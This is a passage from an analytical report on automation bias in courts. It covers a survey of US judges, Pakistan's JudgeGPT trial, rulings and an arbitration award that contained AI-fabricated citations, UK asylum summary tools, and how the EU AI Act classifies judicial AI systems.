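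The most common task was legal research (30%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Only two of the 110 judges who answered this question said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, and two said they used it to make decisions. For these judges, the most likely danger is therefore a research error, such as a missing precedent, rather than a ruling written by AI. Their staff may use AI more. Judges reported that other people in 40% of chambers used it for legal research, and some said they did not know what their clerks did.

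A response rate of 22% limits what can be concluded from these figures. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of nine percentage points either way, but this covers only sampling error, not the possibility that the 390 judges who did not reply differ from the 112 who did. Sixty-nine respondents had used an AI tool. If none of the other 390 had, the share among all 502 would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely. The survey could overstate or understate use, since judges who use AI may have been keener to answer or more reluctant to admit it. Only six appeals judges replied, so the survey provides little information about them, and it provides none about state judges, who make up most of the US judiciary.

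About 51% of judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", but 15 of them had just reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. They may have overlooked occasional use, or they may not think of an AI summary inside Westlaw as AI. The second possibility would matter for automation bias, because a judge who believes she is reading ordinary search results has no reason to be as cautious as she would be with a chatbot.

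Many respondents knew the risks. One described a clerk who, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on a question she had already researched. Ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake. Another had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. Several judges require their staff to verify everything, and one treats citing a hallucinated case as grounds for dismissal. But the survey did not measure how often anyone checks, and the Indian law students' answers suggest that awareness of the risk doesn't reliably predict whether people check.

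Three in five of the US judges said either that their court administration had offered no AI training or that they were not sure whether it had. The Pakistani trial tested whether such training changes what judges do.

### The JudgeGPT trial

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe a trial of JudgeGPT, a generative assistant they built with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and the average judge in the trial decided about 115 cases a month.

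When a judge types a question, JudgeGPT searches 128,292 Pakistani court opinions and 943 statutes for matching keywords. It adds the ten best passages to the question, and a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family writes the answer. Footnotes let the judge open the passages. A hidden instruction tells the model to cite only cases it has been given. This should reduce invented cases, but not misstatements of real ones. A keyword search can also miss a precedent that uses different terms.

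The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, to three groups. The judges came from 118 districts, and all had volunteered for a course.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work | 56 | 212 |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | 10 | 25 |
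| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | – | – |

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and learned to check its answers against the sources. The generic course also had six lectures, which covered search tools, machine learning and the biases of AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

Mehmood and colleagues surveyed the judges before the course and about three months after it. They also used official statistics on cases and appeals in each district, about 4,000 judgments that participants had submitted as coursework, and JudgeGPT's records, including the judges' chats.

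### Training changed how much judges used the tool, and for what

Mehmood and colleagues report that targeted training increased use fourfold compared with generic training. Within 40 weeks of getting access, the targeted group had sent more than 200 prompts per judge and the generic group fewer than 50. The totals in the table differ by even more, but they are a less fair comparison because most judges with targeted training received the tool five to eleven months before the generic group and may have had longer to accumulate logins.

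Use later fell. In March 2025, 692 of the 1,326 registered users logged in at least once. In May 2026, 234 of 1,531 did.

In the main survey analyses, targeted training raised the share of judges who said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week by 13 percentage points. These analyses include only 1,070 of the 1,559 judges, which could distort the results if enthusiasts were more likely to answer. The researchers therefore calculated how small or large the effect could be under unfavourable assumptions about who had dropped out. The standard version of this test gave a range of 2 to 32 points, so it is fairly certain that training increased reported use, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

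In the chat logs, an average of 40% of a judge's conversations with the tool included an open legal question, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person when filing a family suit. Judges asked for improvements to existing text in about 17% of conversations, new text in 15% and specific authorities in 12%. In roughly 18%, the judge handed over substantive work, such as choosing the outcome or writing the reasons with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

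Compared with generic training, targeted training shifted use towards improving text and summarising documents, and away from open legal questions, which the course had presented as especially prone to hallucination. A judge who asks for better grammar in her own draft knows what it should say and can spot a change in meaning fairly easily. If she asks about an area of law she does not know, she has to do the research herself to check the answer. Summarising is less clearly safe than editing, because omissions are hard to spot.

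Targeted training probably made the typical request safer but increased the total number of answers that needed careful checking. Judges who received it sent about four times as many prompts as those with generic training, so they could ask a smaller share of risky questions and still ask more of them overall. If a quarter of the targeted group's prompts were open legal questions, it would have asked about as many as the generic group, even if the generic group had asked nothing else. The average share across all judges was well above a quarter.

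### More cases resolved

Pakistan publishes court statistics by district, not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore worked out what share of each district's judges belonged to the first wave of 487, who trained in March and April 2024. They then tested whether districts with a larger share resolved more cases in 2024, relative to their own earlier record. Their fullest estimate is

extra cases resolved per year = 9,239 × share of judges in the first wave.

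In the median district, the share was about 20%, which gives 1,848 extra cases (95% confidence interval 1,612 to 2,083), or 6.3% of the average district's yearly total. Judges with the tool did not report longer hours or a heavier workload.

This effect is surprisingly large. An average district has about 20 judges, so a share of 20% means four judges, each resolving about 462 extra cases a year, or 38 a month. Yet from March to August 2024, JudgeGPT's registered users averaged only about ten conversations a month each, which would mean nearly four extra cases per conversation. That ratio is hard to believe, even though one conversation could produce a template that a judge reuses in dozens of cases, and the course may have improved her work in other ways.

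The estimate calls for caution for other reasons too. Nationally, the number of cases closed rose by half between 2023 and 2024, from 3.3 million to almost 5 million, far more than JudgeGPT could explain. The method removes any increase common to all districts, but a district where closures grew faster for an unrelated reason could still distort the estimate. When the researchers used the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of the share, the estimate stayed positive, but its 95% interval just included zero. Their summary statistics also list a maximum "share" of 48, although a share cannot exceed 1. This may be only a labelling error, but the whole estimate depends on that variable.

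The court statistics also cannot show that training was essential, because they end in 2024 and the generic-training and control groups did not start until February 2025. The extra cases could have come from the tool, the course or the two together.

### Did the judgments get worse?

The trial found no clear sign of more appeals or visibly worse judgments, which one might expect if judges were resolving cases faster by signing poor drafts. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors. The appeals estimate is for a district where 20% of judges had targeted training, and the other estimates are for judges with targeted training who used the tool.

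| Measure | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases | −0.17 | −0.36 to 0.02 |
| Share of text that detection software classed as AI-generated | +8.5 points | 0.3 to 16.7 |
| Length of judgment | −104 words | −537 to 328 |
| References to statutes and precedents | −2.9 | −8.9 to 3.1 |
| How often GPT-5-mini preferred the later judgment | +16.9 points | −0.3 to 34.1 |

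Districts averaged about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, so the estimated fall in appeals was less than 1%. It was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.082), nor after the strictest correction for testing several outcomes.

Appeals are in any case a weak measure of hidden errors, because a losing party has to notice an error before it can prompt an appeal. Roughly,

extra appeals = extra wrong decisions × (appeal rate for wrong decisions − appeal rate for right ones).

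If losing parties appealed 2% of right decisions and 3% of wrong ones, ten more wrong decisions in every 1,000 cases would add only 0.1 appeals. If nobody notices the errors, the two rates are equal and appeals do not rise, however many errors there are.

The appeal rate can also dip because of timing, even if the decisions are no better. When a district suddenly resolves more cases, the number of resolved cases rises at once, but some of the appeals arrive the next year. These statistics also cover only appeals within the trial courts, where a different judge hears them. Mehmood and colleagues say it may take several years before they can study reversals by higher courts.

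The evidence from judgments covers at most 259 judges, about a sixth of the total. The judges submitted these as coursework, so they may have chosen their better work. Readability did not change. The estimated effect on legal references is too imprecise to be reassuring, because its interval includes a loss of all 7.4 references that the average control-group judgment contained.

GPT-5-mini compared the overall quality of judgments each judge wrote before and after the course. It rated the later judgment better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers then rated 90 pairs without knowing which judgment came first. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0%, so the model's ratings reflect something that lawyers also value.

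The difference may be mostly in presentation. The lawyers and the model compared texts for clarity, conciseness, presentation of facts and legal reasoning. A judgment can do well on all four and still misreport the evidence, which nobody can detect without the case file. The model may also favour the fluent style that models produce, and the course encouraged using AI to improve text, among other tasks. GPT-4o's marking of the Polish exam showed how badly a model can misjudge legal quality. GPT-5-mini is newer, but a lawyer agreeing with it about which of two texts reads better does not show that it can find a wrong holding.

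According to an appendix to the trial, giving judges AI without targeted training may lower the quality of their judgments, but the results do not show this. The estimated effect on quality in the generic-training group was positive, though very imprecise, and did not differ significantly from the estimate for the targeted-training group.

### What the trial can reveal about automation bias

Mehmood and colleagues did not measure over-reliance. The software classified the chats using only the judges' prompts, not the replies, so it could not identify wrong answers. The researchers report neither a hallucination rate for JudgeGPT nor how often judges opened the footnotes that would have let them check an answer. The targeted course taught verification, but the trial did not test whether judges verified more.

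The increase in AI-generated text does not fill this gap, because judges may have checked that text before using it.

Judges in the control group had no access to JudgeGPT, but 55% of those surveyed said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week, presumably through public chatbots. For the survey and the judgments, the trial therefore compared judges who used AI more and had a tool with Pakistani sources with judges who used AI less, through other tools. If AI harms both groups' judgments in the same ways, the comparison would miss much of the harm.

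Researchers may be able to recover some of the missing evidence, because JudgeGPT keeps chat histories and many participants submitted judgments. They could identify false citations in a sample of replies and look for them in the judgments written soon afterwards. This would give a rough over-reliance rate for false citations, though omitted precedents would still be hard to find. It would also avoid planting mistakes in real cases, which would be unethical.

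The trial is still evidence against the view that AI must make judging worse. By May 2026, JudgeGPT's users had held about 135,000 conversations with it, and the judges with targeted training were putting more AI-generated text into their judgments. Serious, widespread damage would probably have had visible effects, such as more appeals or a preference for the older judgments. Instead, the estimates for both point slightly towards improvement, and their intervals largely rule out a large decline in anything these measures can detect.

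JudgeGPT's effect should also be compared with what judges would have done without it. A judge who decides 115 cases a month already makes mistakes, and JudgeGPT may prevent more mistakes than it causes, even if she rarely catches its errors.

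## How have AI errors ended up in rulings and official files?

The researchers who ran the JudgeGPT trial did not look for wrong answers that judges had accepted, but litigants look for such errors because a false citation gives them a reason to challenge a ruling. In a few cases from the United States and Canada, letters and court decisions show step by step how false material got into a ruling, though it is much harder to tell whether automation bias was the cause.

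### Two drafts that skipped review

On June 30, 2025, Julien Neals, a federal district judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. About three weeks later, defence lawyers wrote to him about errors in it. Grassley (2025), a letter to Neals from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, summarises their complaints. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, included quotations that do not appear in the decisions it cited, and misstated the outcomes of some cases. A clerk who only confirmed that each case existed could have missed all of these errors.

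Neals (2025) explained the errors in a letter that the committee published. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone. Both Neals's chambers and the intern's law school prohibited this, but Neals had announced his rule only orally. Drafts normally went through several levels of review, including a citation-checking tool, but the court released an early draft before that review. Neals withdrew the opinion and put his ban in writing. In a footnote to the final opinion, the court admitted that it had issued a preliminary draft by mistake, but did not mention ChatGPT.

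Henry Wingate, a federal district judge in Mississippi, had a similar problem in the same month. On July 20, he issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure, against a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. According to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, among them the Mississippi Library Association, and two defendants whom nobody had sued. It attributed four phrases to the law that are not in it, including "critical race theory". It also cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the court record.

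The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later, and Wingate replaced the order the day after that. He refused to restore the original to the public record and called the errors "clerical". ABA Journal quoted his first response to questions about the errors in the headline of *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

After Grassley wrote to him too, Wingate (2025) did explain. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool that writes answers from web sources, to gather public information about the case. As in New Jersey, the court had released an early draft before its usual review, which Wingate called "a lapse in human oversight". He now requires a second clerk to review every draft and his staff to attach a printout of every cited case to the final version.

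Both judges had an interest in presenting the episode as a filing mistake. Their letters share several sentences almost word for word, including one that calls the ruling a draft "that should have never been docketed", so the accounts are not fully independent. Neither letter explains who filed the draft or whether the judge had read it.

### The fake case that survived the correction

Wingate's corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of a federal appeals court. Mississippi Today searched for the case in July 2025 and could not find it. Wingate's letter to the Senate three months later did not mention the case.

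Wingate went on to block the law with a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order, and Mississippi appealed. In August 2026, the clerk of the Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, told the lawyers to prepare to argue whether a different judge should take over, according to News From The States. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one of the appeal judges asked whether the court could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision.

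On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered the chief district judge to reassign the case. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the opinion confirmed that *Cousins* does not exist and referred to "extraordinarily grave errors". The court imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional. Arrington quotes the opinion's harshest passages, including one that calls the proceedings "a botch job". Only two of the three judges endorsed that language, as the third, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which contains the result.

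The invented material was only one reason for the decision. The majority also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, and it accused the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent," of manipulating the law to serve a policy agenda. The decision therefore does not establish that a judge would lose a case over false citations alone.

Wingate and the Fifth Circuit also disagree about how openly he corrected the order. Wingate wrote that his clerk had recorded the replacement accurately on the docket, the court's public list of filings. According to Robinson, the appeals court found that he had replaced the order without explanation and backdated the new version to July 20. The appeals judges called themselves "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the original to a later motion.

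### When the judge trusts a lawyer

False authorities can also enter a ruling when the judge has not used AI, because in the United States the winning side's lawyer often drafts the order that the judge signs. *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a Georgia Court of Appeals decision, describes a divorce case in which false authorities entered an order this way.

The husband obtained a divorce in 2022 after notifying his wife only through a published notice. The wife, who had moved to Texas, asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response that cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The trial court then rejected the wife's request in an order that Lynch appears to have drafted and that relied on two of those cases.

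The wife pointed out the two fake cases on appeal. Lynch did not address the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 case citations were fictitious or irrelevant. She used one of the fictitious cases to ask for her legal fees. The appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty on her, the most its rules allow, and ordered a new hearing. Appeals courts normally presume that trial courts follow the law, but Watkins held that the two fake cases were enough to rebut that presumption.

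Watkins made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the cases into the order, and wrote that the court could only speculate about the use of AI. If a chatbot did invent them, Lynch may have shown automation bias when she first used them. Automation bias explains her conduct on appeal less well, because by then her opponent had told her that two of the cases in the order did not exist.

The trial judge's mistake was different because, as far as anyone knows, the judge saw only a document from a lawyer, who had a professional duty not to mislead the court. Trusting such a document too much is not automation bias, but the wife still lost her motion. A rule about judges' own use of AI would not have helped her, but requiring lawyers to certify the citations in their proposed orders might have. *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026)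 introduced this requirement in another Georgia court.

### An arbitrator's award in Quebec

Arbitrators are private decision-makers whom the parties choose, and their awards are usually final. The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned an award by a Montreal arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot. A care home operator claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority for a period when the operator had beds available but was not paid. The authority replied that the claim was too late because their agreement allowed only 90 days to raise a dispute.

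Jeanniot heard half a day of argument on July 7, 2025, and dismissed the claim a month later. The operator and its association then found that the award cited legal writing and court decisions that do not exist. According to The Tribune, his legal reasoning consisted entirely of these references.

Proof that the authorities were false was not enough on its own to annul the award, because a Quebec court cannot reconsider the merits of an arbitrator's decision, even if the reasoning is "legally tenuous". It can annul an award only on a few grounds, such as a failure to follow the agreed procedure. Judge Martin Sheehan found such a failure. The parties had agreed that a particular person would decide their dispute, and Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority to the tool and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome" (translation by Daily Jus).

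Sheehan annulled the award in April 2026 and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, as Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports. This appears to be the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted with AI, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. In passages translated by Barry Sookman (2026), Sheehan also noted that lawyers increasingly use language models for research, summaries and transcription, and he quoted another judge's view that courts should welcome and regulate tools that improve access to justice.

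The award would probably have survived if the tool had cited real cases but misstated them, because that would have looked like an ordinary legal error, which a Quebec court has no power to correct. The losing side also had only three months to file its challenges and did so just before the deadline, so an equally serious but less obvious error could easily have become permanent.

### Summaries in asylum files

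Officials' files get less outside scrutiny than rulings because the people they concern may never see the working documents. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools that the British government tested on asylum claims. One summarises transcripts of applicants' interviews, and the other searches and summarises official guidance on conditions in their countries.

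The summary tool saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case, according to EIN, a British immigration law website. Specialists reviewed every summary before caseworkers used it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. A government answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, gives the 9% figure and adds that 23% of users were not fully confident in the remaining summaries.

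If the Home Office used the tool on 1,000 claims without this screening, and the error rate stayed the same, caseworkers would save about 383 hours and receive 90 flawed summaries. If they corrected two-thirds of those, 30 applicants would still face a decision based on a faulty account of their interview. A summary that left out a threat or an arrest might change the outcome, though not every flaw would. A caseworker could find the flaws by reading the full transcript, but this would use up much or all of the 23 minutes saved on each claim.

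The 9% may be an underestimate, since reviewers can overlook omissions too. The share of doubtful users is hard to interpret, because caseworkers who have doubts may also be the ones who check. If the 23 minutes count only caseworkers' time, the pilot's real saving was smaller, because the specialists' reviews also took time.

The pilot could not show how often caseworkers accept a bad summary, because the specialists had removed the bad summaries they found. The Home Office could have tested this by giving caseworkers those summaries and the interview transcripts in a mock exercise, then counting how many summaries they corrected.

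The government told Parliament that the summary tool was not yet in operational use. *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), written for the digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group, says the Home Office intended to launch the summary tool in January 2026 and had been using the search tool since at least November 2025. Screening every summary would be expensive at full scale, so the pilot's results may not carry over to routine use.

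Reports that officials write with a chatbot could be even harder to check than asylum summaries, which a reader can compare with a transcript. If a police or immigration officer types one line about an arrest and asks for a full report, the chatbot has to fill the gaps with plausible details. Unless a camera recorded the arrest or another witness describes it, there may be nothing to check those details against except the officer's memory.

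### Was it automation bias?

Grassley warned against "overreliance on artificial assistance" when he published the two judges' letters, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Overreliance is a natural explanation for these cases, but each could also have other explanations.

| Case | Who used AI | Who else could have caught the error | Did they know about the AI? | Who caught it |
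|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neals | An intern | Clerks and the judge | No, according to Neals | Defence lawyers, after 22 days |
| Wingate | A law clerk | Other clerks and the judge | Unclear | The state's lawyers, after two days |
| Georgia | Possibly the husband's lawyer | The trial judge | Unclear | The wife, on appeal |
| Quebec | The arbitrator | Nobody before the award | – | The losing side, within three months |

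Unsupervised delegation explains much of what happened in the two federal cases. Neals had banned AI in his chambers and did not know that the intern had used it, so if he trusted the draft, he was trusting the intern and his own review process. The intern may have over-relied on ChatGPT, but Neals did not say in his letter whether the intern checked any of its answers. Early drafts are also expected to contain mistakes, and a clerk who leaves unverified citations in one may be planning to check them later, which is reasonable as long as nobody files the draft first.

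Haste may also explain the errors, particularly Wingate's. Temporary restraining orders are urgent, and he issued this one on a Sunday, July 20, 2025. He also told the Senate that he had a very busy docket. But it would have taken only minutes to compare the order's list of plaintiffs with the complaint's and see that 11 names did not belong. This suggests that nobody checked the draft, rather than that someone checked it and deferred to the AI.

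Some users may not know that these tools invent things. A clerk who thinks of Perplexity as a search engine might assume that every case it names comes from a real page. Telling users about the risk should correct that ignorance, but it may not be enough to prevent automation bias. Skitka's students knew that their monitoring aid could fail and followed it anyway. By 2025, lawyers' fake citations had been in the news for two years, so people who work in courts are unlikely to have been completely unaware of the problem, but many may have underestimated how often it occurs.

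The *Cousins* citation is the best evidence that the errors in the Mississippi case were more than a filing mistake. By July 22, Wingate's chambers knew that the order contained inventions, so every remaining citation was suspect. Yet the corrected version still cited a case that a database search would have shown to be invented. Haste could explain this, since the correction took about a day, and so could anchoring, if whoever made the correction started from the flawed text and fixed only the passages the state had complained about.

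The Quebec award comes closest to a clear example of automation bias, because the arbitrator apparently used the tool, made the decision and signed it without a clerk or intern. But Sheehan inferred the lack of review mainly from the result, and an arbitrator who was careless with every source would have produced the same award.

To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know how carefully the same person checks work done by people. If a judge verifies one in ten citations in a clerk's draft and one in ten in a chatbot's, she is careless with both and has no special trust in the machine. She may still be relying on the chatbot too much if it makes more errors than the clerk. Chat histories and database search records could show which sources someone opened and when, but none of the accounts of these four cases includes them.

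### Why known cases give no error rate

The cases show that false AI output can reach a court's official decisions. They are weaker evidence that it survives review, because the judges say the first versions of both federal rulings were not reviewed. The corrected Mississippi order is better evidence that false output survives review.

The number of known cases depends on at least three things:

known cases = rulings written with AI × share with an uncorrected error × share of those errors that someone reports.

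For most courts, nobody knows how many rulings were written with AI or what share of the errors people report, so the number of known cases doesn't show how common errors are. Suppose there are 20 known cases among 4,000 rulings written with the help of AI. If people reported half of the errors, 40 rulings (1%) would be faulty. If they reported one error in 50, 1,000 rulings (25%) would be faulty.

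Some types of error are also far more likely to be reported than others. A party notices at once if a ruling names the wrong plaintiffs, but may never notice a missing precedent. The known cases are therefore mostly fabrications, and would be even if omissions were much more common. They also come disproportionately from disputes in which the losing side had a lawyer with time to read closely. The Mississippi state government had such lawyers, but many people who lose a benefit claim do not.

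Both federal judges removed their faulty rulings from the public docket so that nobody would cite them. That aim was sensible, but the removal makes the errors harder to study. Neals's final opinion refers only to a preliminary draft, so a researcher reading it would not learn that AI was involved.

Auditors could estimate how many rulings contain fake citations by checking a random sample. If they checked every citation in 300 randomly chosen rulings and found no fakes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the rulings contained one. This audit would not detect omitted precedents.

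## Is automation bias a reason for high-risk status under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, does not expressly list automation bias as a reason for treating a system as high-risk. It names the bias in Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Saying that the Act regulates judicial AI because judges tend to defer to machines confuses this oversight requirement with the reasons for high-risk status.

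The claim is still partly true. Several classification rules would make little sense if human reviewers reliably caught a machine's mistakes. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission also cites automation bias as a reason for covering one kind of system, though not one designed for courts.

### What makes a system high-risk

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk, and subjects it to special duties, because of its intended purpose. This is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Annex III lists the high-risk purposes for stand-alone systems. The duties will apply to these systems from December 2, 2027, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updates.

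Five entries in Annex III matter most for legal work. The reasons in this table come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which draw partly on the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles.

| Entry | Main users | Purposes covered | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1(a) | Police | Identifying people at a distance, as in a face search | Inaccurate and discriminatory results, a feeling of surveillance |
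| Point 5(a) | Benefits agencies | Assessing eligibility, granting or withdrawing benefits | Errors and bias that wrongly deny support |
| Point 6 | Police, prosecutors, prisons, probation services | Predicting reoffending, evaluating evidence, profiling suspects | For profiling, harm to due process, data protection and equal treatment |
| Point 7 | Migration and border authorities | Assessing risks, examining asylum and visa applications, identifying people | Vulnerable applicants, harm that may be irreversible |
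| Point 8(a) | Judges and arbitrators | Researching and interpreting facts and law, applying law to facts | Bias, error and opacity, with effects on fair trials and the rule of law |

Recital 61 gives the reasons for the entry on courts and refers to "potential biases, errors and opacity". The context suggests that "biases" means faults in the software, although the word could in theory include a judge's own automation bias. Opacity is a property of a system, and the European Commission's explanation of the entry on benefits refers to systems that may include "biases or errors".

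Another part of recital 61 comes closer to automation bias. It allows AI to support judges but not to replace them, and requires the final decision to remain "a human-driven activity". If a judge signs every AI draft unread, the software has in effect replaced her, even though she formally makes the decision. But the recital does not describe how this might happen or give a tendency to defer to AI as a reason for the high-risk classification.

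Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act does not classify systems as high-risk based on how likely they are to cause automation bias. Two drafting tools with the same purpose have the same classification, even if one shows the source beside every sentence and the other produces polished text with its sources hidden.

The legislature knew about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion in which the European Parliament, referring to experiments, warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgment. But the Parliament used this to argue for training and better oversight of high-risk systems, not for a wider high-risk category, and the Act's recitals do not include the warning.

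### Where the Commission does cite automation bias

In the draft guidelines, the European Commission gives automation bias as one reason why AI lie detectors for migration and border control are high-risk. It writes that even where a person makes the final decision, the output may significantly influence that decision "due to overreliance and automation bias".

The Commission makes a similar point about police tools that predict whether someone will become the victim of a crime. If such a tool underestimates the danger to a woman with a violent partner, officers who over-rely on it may withhold protection from her. For the entry on courts, the draft instead repeats the reasons in recital 61.

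These passages have limited legal weight. The European Commission published the draft guidelines on May 19, 2026. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, the consultation ran until July 23 and the Commission promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the examples below could still change. The final version will not be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless expects national authorities to follow the guidelines.

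### The case for an indirect role

Three features of the classification rules fit a concern about automation bias.

A system can be high-risk under the Act even if it only assists a human decision-maker. A tool that helps a judge interpret the law can qualify without ever recommending a decision. A system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud is high-risk even though a caseworker then investigates, because the flag determines who faces delay and extra scrutiny.

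Exemptions depend on whether the output materially influences a decision. Under recital 53, a system has no material influence if it does not affect the substance, and therefore the outcome, of a human or automated decision.

Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's risk classification. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change the purpose for which a provider sells a system. The maker of a tool that drafts judgments therefore can't avoid high-risk status by requiring a judge to approve every draft.

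The rules seem to assume that reviewers will miss some errors. If judges caught every error in a draft, a bad draft would waste their time but harm no litigant, and there would be much less reason to regulate a system that only assists.

A concern about over-reliance is not necessarily a concern about automation bias, since even a careful judge may accept a wrong draft if the error is very hard to find. The rule on human reviewers also has a simpler explanation, because every provider would add a review step to its manual if that were enough to escape regulation. The Act's structure is consistent with a concern about automation bias but does not prove that the legislature had one.

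Article 7(2) comes closest to making the reviewer's role a criterion for high-risk status. It lists the factors the Commission must consider when adding uses to Annex III, including how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override a decision or recommendation that might cause harm.

Automation bias affects people who can override a machine but don't. Read literally, the Article 7(2) factor on human override could even count against regulation, since a system whose recommendations an official can always reject looks safer than one that acts alone. The Commission could instead consider how often people override such systems in practice, which would take automation bias into account. Article 7(2) governs changes to the list of high-risk uses and does not determine whether a particular system already falls under it.

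### How a listed system can escape

The filter mechanism in Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if the provider intends it only for one of these tasks:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing a text
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
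- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating documents

These exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people, so AI tools that predict whether a defendant or prisoner will reoffend remain in the high-risk category. Several of the experiments described earlier used this kind of advice.

The provider decides whether an exemption applies and must document its reasons before putting the system on the market. Authorities can later overrule the provider and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this leaves a gap in protection, because people may still over-rely on a system that the provider intends only as support, and Article 6(3) contains no standards for the person who makes the decision.

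The Commission's draft, published a year later, partly answers them. To count as "proper", a human review of detected patterns must be "meaningful and comprehensive" and must reconsider the evidence behind the original assessment. But the provider claims the exemption before anyone has used the system, when it cannot know how carefully users will review the patterns.

The exemptions for improving completed work and detecting patterns also rest on the assumption that a person who has already reached a view is reasonably safe from the machine's influence. Agudo and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt this, since judging a case first did little to protect people from a wrong AI rating they saw afterwards. The experiments tested ratings of guilt, so they provide little evidence about grammar correction, but they are more relevant to software that flags when an official's decision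 departs from the usual pattern.

### Which court systems are high-risk?

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a web page that accompanies the draft, contains the examples for courts.

| System | Draft classification | Commission's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk | Helps to interpret facts and law and apply the law |
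| Drafts orders for undisputed debts or small claims | High-risk | Close to the decision |
| Analyses the facts of a case to select precedents | High-risk | Assists in a core judicial task |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside the entry | Records without analysing |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Outside the entry | Organises without evaluating |
| Answers the public's questions on a court website | Outside the entry | Does not assist a judge |
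| Searches and summarises published case law | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Proofreads a judge's draft | Exempt | Improves completed work |
| Checks a judge's draft for factual questions it missed | Exempt | Improves completed work |

A provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. The Commission describes a system that handles repetitive cases by grouping claims by their facts, finding similar past decisions and suggesting text for the ruling. Grouping claims could be exempt on its own, but the whole system is high-risk because its combined output may influence the decision.

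This rule may not cover tools that a court buys separately. In the roofer's case described earlier, one misheard word passed from a transcript into a summary and then into a draft ruling. A single product that did all three jobs would be high-risk. If the court used independent products, the drafting tool would still be high-risk, but the transcription software that made the mistake would not. The summary tool might also be high-risk, because the European Commission leaves open the possibility that software that selects the key arguments from a transcript falls under the entry.

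Legal research tools are difficult to classify. Searching in natural language and summarising the results are exempt, but selecting precedents by analysing the facts of a case is high-risk. Suppose a judge types "tenant stopped paying rent after three months without heating" into a case-law database. Her search involves some of both, because the results depend on the facts she typed and the summaries influence which cases she opens. The tool's classification may therefore depend on how its provider describes it, although the risk of missing a better precedent is the same either way.

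### Outputs far from the decision can still shape it

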